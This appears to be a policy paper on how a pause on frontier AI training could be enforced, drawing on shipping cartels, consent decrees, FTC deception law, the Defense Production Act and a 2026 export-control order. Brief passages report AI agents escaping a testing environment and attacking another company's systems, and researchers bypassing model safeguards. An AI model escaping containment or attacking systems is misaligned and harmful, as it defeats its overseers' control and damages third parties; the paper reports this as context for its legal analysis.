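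Under one such contract, a line that carried more than its share of passengers paid £4 for each extra one to lines that had carried too few. The cheapest steerage ticket cost about £5.50, so the payment took most of that fare. Fines started at £250 for a small breach and £2,500 for a serious one, and an arbitrator set the exact amount. An independent secretary collected passenger counts every week.

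The lines did make these payments and take disputes to arbitration. Deltas, Sicotte and a colleague had earlier estimated that cartels cut westbound steerage traffic by more than 20% when they operated effectively. Competitors can therefore hold one another to a limit on output, at least for a while. But a rate war lasted from late 1903 through 1904, and another followed in 1907. Quarrels among members threatened these cartels more than outside competition did.

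The same companies never managed to divide first- and second-class cabin traffic among themselves, because their ships differed too much in speed and luxury. They also failed to agree on limits to capacity or quality. AI developers compete mainly on quality, so their market resembles cabin travel more than steerage. If a pause agreement bans undeclared training runs, an enforcer can count violations, whereas a quota on capability would lead to the kind of disputes that defeated the cabin agreements.

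After 1916, shipping conferences serving American ports could obtain antitrust immunity by having the government approve their agreements. One conference of lines sailing from Japan hired an accounting firm as a "neutral body" to investigate complaints and impose fines. *Trans-Pac. Freight Conf. Of Japan v. Fed. Mar. Bd* (1962), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., describes the conference's dispute with a member, States Marine. In 1959 the accountants asked for the line's records after a complaint about shipments of mandarin oranges. States Marine refused to open its New York books, and the accountants fined it $10,000. When it refused again after a second complaint, they fined it $15,000.

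States Marine gave notice of withdrawal after each fine and complained to the shipping regulator, which ordered the conference to stop collecting the fines. The court set that order aside because Congress had not given the regulator the power to suspend fines while it considered a complaint. But the regulator separately invalidated a series of fines because the neutral body was not as independent as the agreement required, and another appeals court upheld that ruling in 1963.

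The conference then relaxed its neutrality rule, and States Marine sued again. In *States Marine Lines, Inc. v. Fed. Mar. Comm'n* (1967), the D.C. Circuit accepted surprise inspections, 15 days for a defense, and maximum fines that rose from $10,000 for a first offense to $30,000 for a fourth. It objected that the neutral body could act as prosecutor and judge even when the accuser was the body's own client. The court added that conferences had tried to stop secret discounts "without notable success".

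For an AI pause, this is a reason to settle the panel's independence and procedure before anyone pays a deposit. A rule that lets D see and answer the evidence might delay the decision by a week, but the signatories could lose the whole forfeiture if the hearing is unfair.

States Marine also belonged to the Pacific Coast European Conference, where it tried to escape punishment by resigning. In August 1967, the conference accused it of secret rebates. States Marine left on December 1, and the remaining members then fined it $130,000. In *Pacific Coast European Conference v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1970), the D.C. Circuit upheld the regulator's decision to void the fine, because the conference had no fair procedure for imposing one. But the court allowed the conference to retry States Marine under new, fairer rules, even though the line had left before the conference adopted them.

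The judges did not want a member to "beat the rap" by resigning. They doubted that a later lawsuit could replace the conference's own procedure, because the parties might argue for years about which country's courts should hear it, and the evidence would be scattered abroad. They added that the loss would be almost impossible to prove without a liquidated damages clause. The ruling supports letting the panel keep its authority over a company that leaves after an accusation. But the judges relied on a 1961 law that required the regulator to reject any conference agreement without effective policing. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has no such requirement.

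A deposit should also remain in place after membership ends. The United Nations code for shipping conferences lets a conference of shipping lines require a financial guarantee from new members (FCDO, 1987). The guarantee covers debts still outstanding when a line withdraws or the conference expels it. A pause agreement could hold deposits for some months after the pause ends, in case evidence of a secret training run appears late.

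Keeping the deposit of a company that withdrew lawfully would be much riskier, because it would punish the company for using its right to leave under part 332. American shipping law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires each shipping conference agreement to let members withdraw on reasonable notice "without penalty". It also requires conferences to use an independent neutral body if any member asks.

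Antitrust immunity and official policing did not make the shipping conferences very effective cartels. *The Effectiveness of Collusion Under Antitrust Immunity* (Clyde and Reitzes, 1995), a Federal Trade Commission staff study, examined a period when the Federal Maritime Commission was policing published rates at no cost to the conferences. The Maritime Commission imposed more than $12 million in penalties between 1985 and mid-1989. The study found no statistically significant relationship between freight rates and a conference's share of the route, although larger shares should have meant higher rates if the conferences had been acting as perfect cartels.

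The shipping conferences are imperfect evidence about a pause, because any line could enter their routes and members could undercut one another without cheating by openly announcing their own rates. A frontier developer faces fewer potential entrants, and a pause could forbid exceptions. Still, conference members kept competing even though the conferences had legal immunity and a government agency looking for cheats.

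### Sealift commitments in return for government cargo

The Defense Department gives shipping lines a reason to join a section 708 agreement and stay in it. Under the Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement, lines promise the military ships and related services for wars and emergencies. In return, according to the Maritime Administration, they get priority access to the Defense Department's peacetime cargo.

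The Maritime Administration's *Voluntary Intermodal Sealift Agreement; Extension and Modification* (2024) sets out the current terms, which run until October 2029. A shipping line that wants peacetime defense contracts must commit at least half of its US-flag capacity to the final stage of mobilization. It can improve its chances of winning cargo by committing more capacity than the minimum to the earlier stages. The military uses participants' US-flag ships before US-flag ships outside the agreement. Each participant also signs a separate contract that legally obliges it to provide the ships and sets out how the government will pay.

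A participant can leave on 30 days' notice, but if its emergency work will take longer than that, it must finish the work first. Its separate defense contracts continue. As with tankers, a line that takes a federal subsidy from the Maritime Security Program may not leave during the original term of its subsidy contract. Leaving can also mean a long wait to return. Under a 2011 notice published by the Government Publishing Office, there was only one planned enrollment period for priority in the following fiscal year's cargo awards, unless a line moved a ship into US registry.

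The agreement dates from 1997, and the government has renewed it repeatedly, which suggests the exchange suits the participating shipping lines. But they have less reason to defect than an AI developer would, because the government pays them for the capacity it uses, while a paused developer gives up the work it most wants to do.

### Government contracts as a stake for AI companies

A pause agreement could reserve some federal AI contracts for signatories. Existing contracts would need a clause making participation in the pause a condition, because breaking a separate agreement does not automatically breach a contract to supply software.

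Government contracts currently seem too small to deter a company in Firm D's position. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even if the full $200 million were profit and D lost all of it, the minimum deposit would fall only from $7.5 billion to $7.3 billion. Lost government business could replace the deposit entirely only if D stood to lose $7.5 billion in profit, which at a 20% profit margin means $37.5 billion in sales.

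The government could add other benefits, such as data center sites on federal land or faster permits. If losing a site cost D another $3 billion, the minimum deposit would fall to $4.3 billion. But officials might not withdraw the benefits if the military depended on D's models, and they might withdraw them to punish D over an unrelated dispute. The contracts should specify which benefits D would lose, and tie the loss to the panel's finding or to D's departure from the agreement.

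The prospect of losing benefits can discourage a company from withdrawing lawfully, which a deposit probably cannot do. If D gives notice, waits 15 days and starts training, it gets its deposit back but loses any priority reserved for participants, just as a shipping line does when it leaves the sealift agreement. Benefits worth far less than $10 billion might be enough, because the other firms could restart soon after D and reduce what it gains by leaving. If that gain fell to $1 billion, benefits worth slightly more would give D a financial reason to stay.

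## Consent decrees and agency orders

A deposit limits Firm D's loss to the sum it posted, but if D disobeys a court order, a judge can keep increasing the penalties until D stops training. The signatories could get such an order through a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. D would have to sign it before the pause began, because a court cannot enter a consent decree against a company that refuses.

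### How a settlement becomes a court order

A consent decree settles a lawsuit, so somebody has to sue first. If the Justice Department sues under the antitrust laws, the Tunney Act of 1974 governs the settlement. Collins (2026), in *The Consent Decree Approval Process*, describes the usual steps:

1. The Department negotiates the terms, then files the complaint and the proposed decree. It adds a competitive impact statement, which explains the alleged violation and how the decree would remedy it.
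2. If the case concerns a merger that has not yet closed, the companies agree to obey the proposed decree immediately. The judge usually signs this interim agreement within two or three days, which makes it a court order.
3. The Department publishes the proposal, takes public comments for at least 60 days and responds to them.
4. The judge decides whether the decree is in the public interest and, if so, enters it as a final judgment.

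Judges almost never reject these settlements, but the review can be slow. In June 2025 the Department settled its challenge to Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks. State attorneys general objected, partly out of concern about political influence, according to Law360's *DOJ's HPE Merger Settlement Approved Over State Objections*. The judge did not approve the settlement until August 2026. He praised the states for exposing "machinations at the DOJ" but ruled that they had not shown that the settlement was against the public interest (Cooney 2026, *It's final! Judge says HPE's Juniper acquisition is complete*).

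A review that long would outlast a six-month pause, so the signatories would depend on the interim order. The Department can also withdraw its consent before the judge enters the final judgment, so an administration that turned against the pause could abandon the decree during the comment period.

### Why contempt is stronger than a contract claim

In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), a firefighters' union challenged a consent decree on promotions. The U.S. Supreme Court described consent decrees as part contract and part judgment. It quoted an argument that decrees are easier to enforce than contracts because someone enforcing a decree does not have to prove again that the bargain was valid. If D restarted its run, another party to the decree could ask the judge to hold D in contempt.

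Civil contempt is meant to make the company obey or to compensate the people it harmed. The judge can impose daily fines or jail the responsible executives until the company complies. The evidence must normally be clear and convincing, but since 2018 the Antitrust Division has written a lower standard into its decrees, which requires showing only that a violation is more likely than not. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a jury if the penalty is serious.

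Daily fines can grow quickly. In 1988 the city of Yonkers, New York, refused to carry out a consent decree on public housing. A federal judge fined it $100 for the first day and doubled the fine each day, a rate at which the total would have passed $10 billion on the 27th day. An appeals court capped the fine at $1 million a day, and the city council gave in as the fine approached that level. Under the same cap, a company like D could pay the fine every day for the rest of a six-month pause and lose less than $200 million, so a judge would need to set a much higher cap for D.

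The judge would also have to time the fines carefully. In *United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge announced fines for each future violation of a strike injunction and then imposed more than $64 million. The Supreme Court treated $52 million of this as criminal punishment, which required a jury trial. The union could no longer avoid those fines by obeying. The judge should therefore order D to stop by a deadline and start daily fines only if D misses it.

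The other signatories could ask for compensation for the 45 days before anyone noticed the run. The Supreme Court held in *Leman v. Krentler-Arnold* (1932) that a patent owner could recover the profits a competitor had made by violating an injunction. An award based on D's profits would be closer to D's $10 billion than one based on the cost of the rivals' idle chips, though D might not have made a profit yet.

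A decree also takes away D's right to leave by letter. Under the contract, D's letter left a court only ten days to enforce the pause. A letter under part 332 might end D's membership of the section 708 agreement, but D would still have to obey the judge. If fines began on day 55 of a 182-day pause, a fine of about $79 million a day over the remaining 127 days would cancel D's expected gain.

Contempt requires a clear order. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a judge should not hold a party in civil contempt if there was a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred its conduct. If the decree banned "frontier training" without defining it, D could probably show such doubt. A ban on undeclared training runs above a fixed amount of computation would leave much less room for doubt.

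The decree could appoint a monitor with access to D's job logs and a duty to report violations to the court. Embedded evaluators have no such duty under their published terms. If D dismissed the monitor or withheld the logs, that would itself be contempt.

### Changing or ending a decree

D could ask the judge to relax the decree. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a party seeking to modify a decree must show that the facts or law have changed significantly and that its proposed modification fits the new circumstances. It might show that compliance has become much more onerous, that unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or that enforcing it would harm the public interest. D might argue that a foreign developer was about to overtake the American companies. But a party that relies on something it anticipated when it signed has a heavy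 burden, and every signatory would anticipate foreign competition.

*Rufo* concerned a jail, and courts may be stricter with companies. In *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, Goldfarb (1997) argued that antitrust cases should keep an older rule, which requires a defendant to show that a change would not defeat the decree's main purpose. The two appeals courts that had applied *Rufo* to antitrust decrees by then still required this. Restarting a forbidden training run would defeat the purpose of a pause, so D would probably lose a request to change the decree to allow it. D would also have to obey the decree while it waited for a ruling.

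The drafters should still list the events that would end the pause early, such as a foreign developer releasing a model above a stated capability level. Otherwise a judge who knows little about AI might have to decide during an emergency whether the pause had become dangerous.

### A lawsuit that a pause could settle

The main difficulty with a consent decree is finding a legal claim to base it on. In *Local No. 93*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that a federal court is more than "a recorder of contracts", so parties cannot get an injunction just by agreeing to one. A decree must resolve a real dispute within the court's jurisdiction, fall within the general scope of the complaint, and further the aims of the law on which the complaint relies. It can grant more than a judge could have ordered after a trial, but the parties cannot agree to break the law.

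An antitrust complaint is a poor basis for a pause. The Department would be accusing the companies of competing too little, and the decree would make them compete even less. Under the Tunney Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2011), the judge must consider the decree's effect on competition. If the Department and the companies arranged the suit to obtain a pause, it might not be a real dispute. The decree also would not protect the companies from lawsuits by subscribers, because the Court made clear in *Local No. 93* that consent does not shield parties from claims that their conduct is illegal.

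Antitrust decrees usually protect or increase output, while a pause decree would cap it. For example, when 12 states settled their challenge to Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery in September 2026, Paramount agreed to release at least 30 films in theaters in each of the first two years and 32 in each of the next three, according to Xinhua's *U.S. federal judge clears way for Paramount-Warner merger after approving states' settlement* (2026).

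### The decree against the carmakers

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls for cars. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the suit alleged delays going back to 1953. The federal government had itself encouraged the companies to work together on these devices.

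The case never reached trial, and the companies admitted nothing. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the parties negotiated for eight months after the suit began, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969). States, counties and cities tried to join the case, mostly to force a trial or an admission that would help them sue for treble damages. The judge refused to let them, but the Justice Department had to keep the grand jury's evidence where claimants could seek it by subpoena.

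The carmakers were accused of holding back technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers in a pause would be holding back technology they consider dangerous. A judge applying the rule of reason might give weight to that difference. But both are agreements among competitors to develop something more slowly, and after *Professional Engineers* a court might refuse to accept safety as a justification. The case also shows that companies would take a legal risk by pausing on officials' informal encouragement, since the government can encourage cooperation and later sue over it.

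The carmakers' decree prohibited coordination, so it is a better model for a subscriber who wants to stop a pause than for a company that wants to enforce one. Its enforcement terms would still be useful in a pause decree. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) in the carmakers' case let Department officials copy company records, interview employees and demand written reports under oath. Any party could ask the court to enforce the judgment or punish a violation. The judgment also bound outsiders who knew about it and acted with a carmaker to break it. A similar clause could put a cloud provider in contempt if it knew about the pause decree and kept supplying computing power for D's run.

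The decree's history also suggests that officials could not quietly release a signatory. In August 1981 the Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew parts of it. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected, and in Curtis (1981), *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, the judge set the deal aside because the parties had skipped the Tunney Act's procedures. The weaker 1982 version that followed had a five-year term. The Act requires officials to explain a change publicly, but they can still choose not to enforce an existing decree.

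### Claims that fit better

If D broke the pause, A, B, C and E could sue it for breach of contract, and if D settled, a judge could enter the settlement as a decree. The dispute would be real, and ordering D to stop would enforce the contract it had broken. This would do little about D's first breach unless D settled quickly, but a second breach would be contempt of court. Goldfarb notes that courts are also less willing to relax decrees between private companies. The parties would still need an antitrust exemption.

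An accident could provide another basis. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a class action over the attack accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-access law. OpenAI could settle such a case by agreeing not to train similar agents until it had fixed its containment. That restriction would fit the complaint but bind only OpenAI. Pausing five companies this way would require a valid claim against each, and if they coordinated their settlements, subscribers could argue that they had made an agreement among competitors.

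State attorneys general could bring some of these claims without the federal government's help. In the Paramount case, the states sued in July, after the Justice Department had cleared the merger. They announced the settlement on September 21, and the judge approved it on September 30. The Tunney Act did not apply, because it covers only settlements that the United States proposes.

### Could a broken pledge be deceptive?

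The FTC has a claim of its own against companies that mislead the public. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the agency doesn't need a contract to enforce it. Under its 1983 policy statement, it must show:

- a representation, an omission or a practice;
- that is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances;
- and that is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product.

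Suppose D tells the public every month that it has paused, while training in secret. That claim is explicit and false, but D would argue that it isn't material, because people choose a chatbot for its price and quality. The FTC generally presumes that explicit claims are material, and some business customers probably care whether a supplier keeps its safety promises. But D could point to the subscribers' lawsuit against the slowdown and argue that its customers would have been pleased to learn of the secret training.

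An open breach is harder to call deceptive. D's original promise to pause was misleading if D never meant to keep it, but companies can change their minds honestly. Once D announces the run, it is no longer misleading anyone. If D leaves lawfully and says so, there is no deception. The pause agreement could strengthen the FTC's case by requiring each company to regularly publish a signed statement that it has started no restricted run, because a false statement of fact is easier to prove than a dishonest intention.

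The White House accord would support only a narrow claim, because a company can train a new model without breaking the accord. A phrase such as "robust internal controls" is probably too vague to prove false. The FTC would have a much better case if a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls.

Even a strong case might not stop the training run. An order against deception normally forbids D only from lying about the pause, so D can comply by telling the truth and continuing to train. The FTC has sometimes gone further, as in 2021, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete models developed using the photos of customers it had allegedly misled. The FTC could ask for the same remedy against D, but Everalbum's alleged deception concerned the data used in its models. D's lie gave it a head start over its rivals, and a court might not consider deleting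 the model a reasonable response to misleading consumers.

### Penalties for the first and second offense

The FTC usually cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first deceptive practice, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* explains. It can if the company broke a specific FTC rule or an existing order. According to Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You*, it also can if the FTC had already condemned the same conduct in an earlier order and the company knew the conduct was deceptive. No such order on AI pauses appears to exist. The Supreme Court also ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the agency cannot use its main injunction power to recover money for consumers.

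After a final order, each violation can cost up to $53,088, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts*. The total depends on how a court counts violations. Each day of a continuing failure to obey is a separate violation, so 45 days would cost D at most $2.4 million. If a court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, about 188,000 customers would bring the maximum to $10 billion. Judges can impose less than the maximum, and a company and the FTC often settle on a figure before a judge has to count violations.

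Facebook paid the largest penalty for violating an FTC order. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled without paying a penalty. The final order, issued in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In March 2018, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook again. In July 2019 it announced a settlement that included a $5 billion penalty for violating the 2012 order and required closer oversight by Facebook's board. A judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

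That penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, and Facebook's shares rose on the day the press first reported the figure. It was also unusually large. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million for violating an FTC privacy order, and in 2022 Twitter paid $150 million. If D were sure to face a $5 billion penalty, it would lose half of its expected gain. If D thought it had an even chance of escaping the penalty, the expected cost would be $2.5 billion. D would also have the model long before it paid.

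The FTC could obtain the larger penalties only if it had an order in place before the pause. It could not issue one as a precaution, because it would need reason to believe that a company had already broken the law. An existing privacy order against an AI company would not help much either, since it covers different promises.

### Who could act against Firm D

The timing depends mostly on whether D is already under an order when it restarts the run.

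| Route | Who can start it | Likely time until an effective order or penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Contempt of a decree that D signed | A party to the decree | One or two weeks for an emergency order |
| First deception case | FTC | Several months if D settles, often years if it fights |
| Penalty for violating an FTC order | FTC or Justice Department | 16 months to a settlement in Facebook's case |
| State consumer-protection suit | State attorney general | Weeks for a temporary order, possibly years for penalties |

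Federal officials might choose not to act. After the accord was signed, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC, as Duball notes. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson might have little interest in protecting the companies' pause, although he could still object to a company lying about it. Private parties cannot sue under section 5, so the other signatories could not bring the case themselves if the FTC refused.

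A decree has a similar weakness if the federal government is the only plaintiff. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court noted that only parties to a consent decree can enforce it, even if it was meant to benefit others. A judge can appoint a private lawyer to prosecute criminal contempt if federal prosecutors decline, but the president can pardon the offense, as the Court held in *Ex parte Grossman* (1925). The safest design would make the other signatories, and perhaps a state, parties with an express right to seek civil contempt, so that they could act regardless of the administration's view of the pause.

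Without a decree, a state attorney general could sue D for misleading the state's consumers. California allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that counted each of 4 million misled subscribers as a violation could in theory impose $10 billion. A, B, C and E might also sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, which lets competitors recover a defendant's profits. They would have to show that D's assurances were part of its commercial promotion and made them lose business. If they instead lost time because they trusted D, a fraud claim would fit better.

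### An order forbidding coordination

The subscribers' pending class action could produce an order that makes a pause harder. The Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction against threatened harm from an antitrust violation. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, a set of private suits that followed the carmakers' decree, the carmakers argued that the court should not order anything more because the decree had already stopped the conduct. The AI companies can't make that argument because they have no earlier decree.

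The companies could try to settle by promising not to coordinate the pace of development. If they never made the agreement that the subscribers allege, the promise would change little about what they do now. But once a judge entered it as an order, signing a pause could put them in contempt. An antitrust exemption would not automatically cancel the order, so the companies would have to ask the judge to modify it. Under *Rufo*, a judge may modify a decree when new law permits what the decree was designed to prevent, but is not always required to.

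Without an exception for government-approved agreements, D could restart its training run and say that it was obeying the court. The carmakers' 1982 judgment had such an exception for any agreement that the Justice Department accepted in writing. The subscribers might agree to something similar, since they have said they do not object to the companies seeking an exemption.

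## Mandatory orders under existing law

A contract or a consent decree binds Firm D only because D signed it. An order from the executive branch could bind D whether or not it agreed, but the president needs a statute that authorizes the order. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), that he had no power to do so because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given it to him. Officials who wanted to stop D on the day it defected would therefore have to use existing laws, and Congress wrote the most likely ones to deal with factories, exports and foreign enemies.

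### Whether Title I is still in force

Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the president the broadest of these powers over domestic industry. It is in force now but, like most of the Act, will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. Congress missed an earlier deadline of September 30, 2025. The Act lapsed that October and November, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then revived it until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). A stopgap spending law enacted on September 2 set the current date (text in the Congressional Record; GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*).

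Section 708 would survive another lapse because Congress has made its antitrust protections permanent (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). The government could then still approve a pause, but it could no longer use Title I to order one.

The Act lapsed in October 1990. Congress renewed it in August 1991 and backdated the renewal. Backdating can validate government contracts made during a lapse, but the Constitution forbids Congress to make past conduct criminal, so D could train during a lapse without risking prosecution under Title I. The law firm Haynes Boone advises that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably place new orders under existing ones.

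A longer renewal might come with narrower powers. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act by five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would limit the president's use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. At present the president need only consider an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

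### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred using its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hegseth wanted the department's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use", and he gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept his terms.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Act, and distinguishes two kinds of power in the statute. The government can put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, and routinely does. It can also compel a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions that the president chooses. Officials have barely used the allocation power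 since the Korean War, apart from redirecting some medical supplies during the pandemic, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

The legality of Hegseth's demand depended partly on whether he wanted an existing product or a new one. If he wanted the same Claude model without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that it was only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it sold no unrestricted version. Forcing the company to retrain Claude would look much more like demanding a new product, which the Act doesn't clearly authorize. By default, Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply.

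Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to obey a formal order under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which a judge can do within days. He also thought Hegseth might not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behavior. The threat did not change Anthropic's behavior. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk that month, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

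### Using Title I to stop a training run

Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply something it was withholding, whereas officials enforcing a pause would want D to stop working. A priority order is poorly suited to that because it moves the government ahead of other customers, and D's training run isn't a customer's order.

The Pentagon could try to block the run by buying D's computing time. Buying the 137 days left in the pause after day 45 would cost about $658 million, at the $4.8 million a day assumed earlier for 100,000 chips. The department would need both the money and a genuine use for the chips. The September stopgap makes this harder because it bars agencies from starting projects that had no funding in fiscal 2026. A compelled contract to keep the chips idle would be even harder to defend, because D doesn't offer that as a service.

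The allocation power fits better. Under part 700 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department can issue an allocation directive that requires a company to stop producing an item, or forbids it from using particular materials, services or facilities. The Act's definition of facilities covers most buildings and the services related to their use, which should include data centers. Read literally, these provisions would let the department order D to stop using its chips for the restricted run.

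The government has used a similar power to shut down an industry. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close, so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals the military needed. The owners later demanded compensation, but the Supreme Court refused it in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had not taken possession of the mines and wartime restrictions of this kind were temporary. Congress later modeled the Defense Production Act on the wartime laws that gave the board its powers.

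But the board closed the gold mines to free resources for other work, whereas a pause would leave D's chips idle. D would argue that allocating a resource means deciding who gets to use it, and that Congress never authorized officials to suppress a technology by allocating it to nobody. The Commerce Department's rule supports D, because it allows allocation only when supplies are too short for priority orders to meet defense needs, or when those orders would badly disrupt the civilian economy. The department could amend the rule or redirect D's chips to defensive work, such as finding software flaws before the next models can exploit them. Redirecting the chips would be closer to the gold mine order, if the defensive work was real and needed that many chips.

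Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find under the Act that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. An order limited to D might not require these findings, but a ban on large training runs at every company might.

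D would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein thinks the doctrine weighs against reading Title I to cover more than priority access to existing products, although he notes that Congress plainly meant the Act to authorize some compulsion. D could also object under the First Amendment. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it is unsettled whether a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, count as speech. An order that stopped every training run above a certain size would be easier to defend than one that dictated a model's values.

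Government approval of the pause could help officials defend an allocation order. The sponsor's certification of an agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act resembles the judgment about national defense that Title I of the Act requires. The company would have trouble calling the government's fears absurd after joining an agreement based on them. The certification would also give a judge a formal finding that officials made before the dispute began, though it would not settle whether the power to allocate includes the power to prohibit.

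### Penalties and protection under the Act

Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The prison term might worry D's executives more than the fine. A general federal sentencing law also allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offense, so prosecutors could in theory seek $20 billion from D. They would have to prove the gain to a jury, which would be difficult because D would not yet have earned anything from a half-trained model.

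The government would probably do better to ask a judge for an injunction. The Act lets it do so without posting the security that A, B, C and E would need for a preliminary injunction in their contract case. If D disobeyed the injunction, it would face contempt fines large enough to matter. But the injunction power applies to violations of the Act, so it probably doesn't cover a company that merely breaks a voluntary agreement under section 708.

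Under section 707 of the Act, no one is liable for damages for obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Commerce could order a cloud provider to stop supplying D, and the provider would then have a defense if D sued it for breach of contract. An order would also avoid the boycott problems that a joint refusal by D's rivals would raise.

The government could also use the Act to find out about D's run. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the information-gathering power in Title VII to require developers to report training activities and safety tests. Trump revoked that order in 2025, but a president could issue another while Title VII remains in force. A new order could cover training inside a company, which most of the other powers do not, but it could only make D disclose the run. A company defecting in secret would then have to lie to the government,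 whereas now it only has to deceive its rivals. Knowingly making a false report to federal officials is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of five years.

### The export-control order of June 2026

Export law gave the government a faster way to act against an AI company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that took effect immediately. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including foreign nationals in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

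The department acted after an American company warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The bypass reportedly exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic called the particular weaknesses minor and common to other models.

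Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a license for specified exports. Just Security describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. This one was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The letter cited two sources of authority:

- the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
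- a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence agencies in particular countries, including China and Russia.

On June 26 Commerce exempted a list of trusted organizations and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. In its letter, Commerce wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases for the two models (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Commerce then withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable was publicly available again by July 1. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

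The order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein called it plausible, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a stretch to treat a user's exchange with a model as an export, since the user gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. It also notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it.

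Commerce could respond that foreign developers with access to a model can copy its abilities by training their own systems on its answers. The Harvard Law Review finds a weakness in that argument, because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the controls about a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. Challengers also have fewer arguments than usual, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the ordinary review of agency decisions.

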